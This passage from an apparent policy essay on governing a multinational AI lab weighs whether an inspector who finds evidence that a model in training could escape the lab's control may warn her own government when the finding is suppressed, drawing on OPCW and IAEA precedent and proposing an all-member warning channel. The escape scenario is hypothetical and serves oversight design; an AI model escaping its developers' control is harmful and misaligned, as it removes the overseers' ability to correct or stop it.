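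The OPCW did not accuse either man of informing his own government. The dispute is still relevant to a joint lab because an inspector can sincerely but wrongly believe that management has suppressed a finding. If Whelan's account of the reply is fair, the dispute also suggests that reminding a dissenter of his secrecy agreement is a poor way to settle a scientific objection.

### Whether an overseer may warn her own government

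Suppose a Japanese inspector at a joint lab finds strong evidence that a model in training could escape the lab's control, but the head of the safety authority gives in to pressure from management and suppresses the result. Under rules like the OPCW's, the inspector would commit a breach if she told the Japanese government.

There are good arguments for an absolute duty of silence. States admit foreign inspectors because they expect them to work for the organization, and the UNSCOM affair shows how much damage a suspicion of spying can do. An exception for grave danger would be easy to abuse. An intelligence service could tell its country's citizens on the staff to describe anything useful as a grave danger, and other members might respond by withholding their secrets from all inspectors. A government that learns from a warning what a model can do may also want the model more. And the inspector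 might be wrong, and her government could act on the mistake before anyone corrected it.

The case for an exception to confidentiality is that secrecy is supposed to make oversight possible. If the authority is hiding a danger, an inspector who stays silent protects people who have stopped doing their job. Her government might be able to force a council meeting or, if it hosts the computers, cut the power. A breach of confidentiality would do little harm compared with the catastrophe it prevented. Many inspectors in that position would probably speak regardless of the rule, so an absolute ban might mainly silence the most conscientious ones.

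The choice depends largely on whether the inspector has any other way to give a warning. If she doesn't, the argument for an exception is strong. But a right to warn only one's own government would still be unfair, because members without a citizen on the inspection team would get no warning, and a government that did could exploit the information before the others knew.

Giving all members equal notice would avoid much of this. The IAEA's Statute requires something similar when states break their nuclear commitments. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a violation, it must inform all members, as well as the UN Security Council and General Assembly. A joint lab would need a faster route that its leaders could not block, since they might be responsible for the suppression.

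The treaty could let any two inspectors of different nationalities send a warning to every member government at the same time. Requiring two nationalities would make it harder for one intelligence service to misuse the channel. The warning would identify the training run, the kind of danger and the strength of the evidence, but leave out methods that would help someone copy the model. Management could attach a reply but could not delay or edit the warning. The council would then have to meet within a day or two, and the run would pause until the council had heard the inspectors.

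Equal notice also has risks. Each additional recipient could leak the information, and a frightened government might seize the model or start a rival project. Some dangers are hard to describe without revealing how to exploit them. Two inspectors could also make the same mistake, especially if both relied on the same faulty test. These risks are probably easier to manage than those of a private warning, because every government would know what the others had heard and could ask the authority to check it.

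The channel would still fail in rare cases, for instance if management had cut the lab's communications and the inspector could reach only her own embassy. The treaty could keep the ban on private warnings but let an independent tribunal waive punishment if she had tried to reach all the members, revealed no more than necessary and had good evidence of imminent danger. Her government would have to pass the warning on to the other members immediately, and would breach the treaty if it kept the warning to itself.
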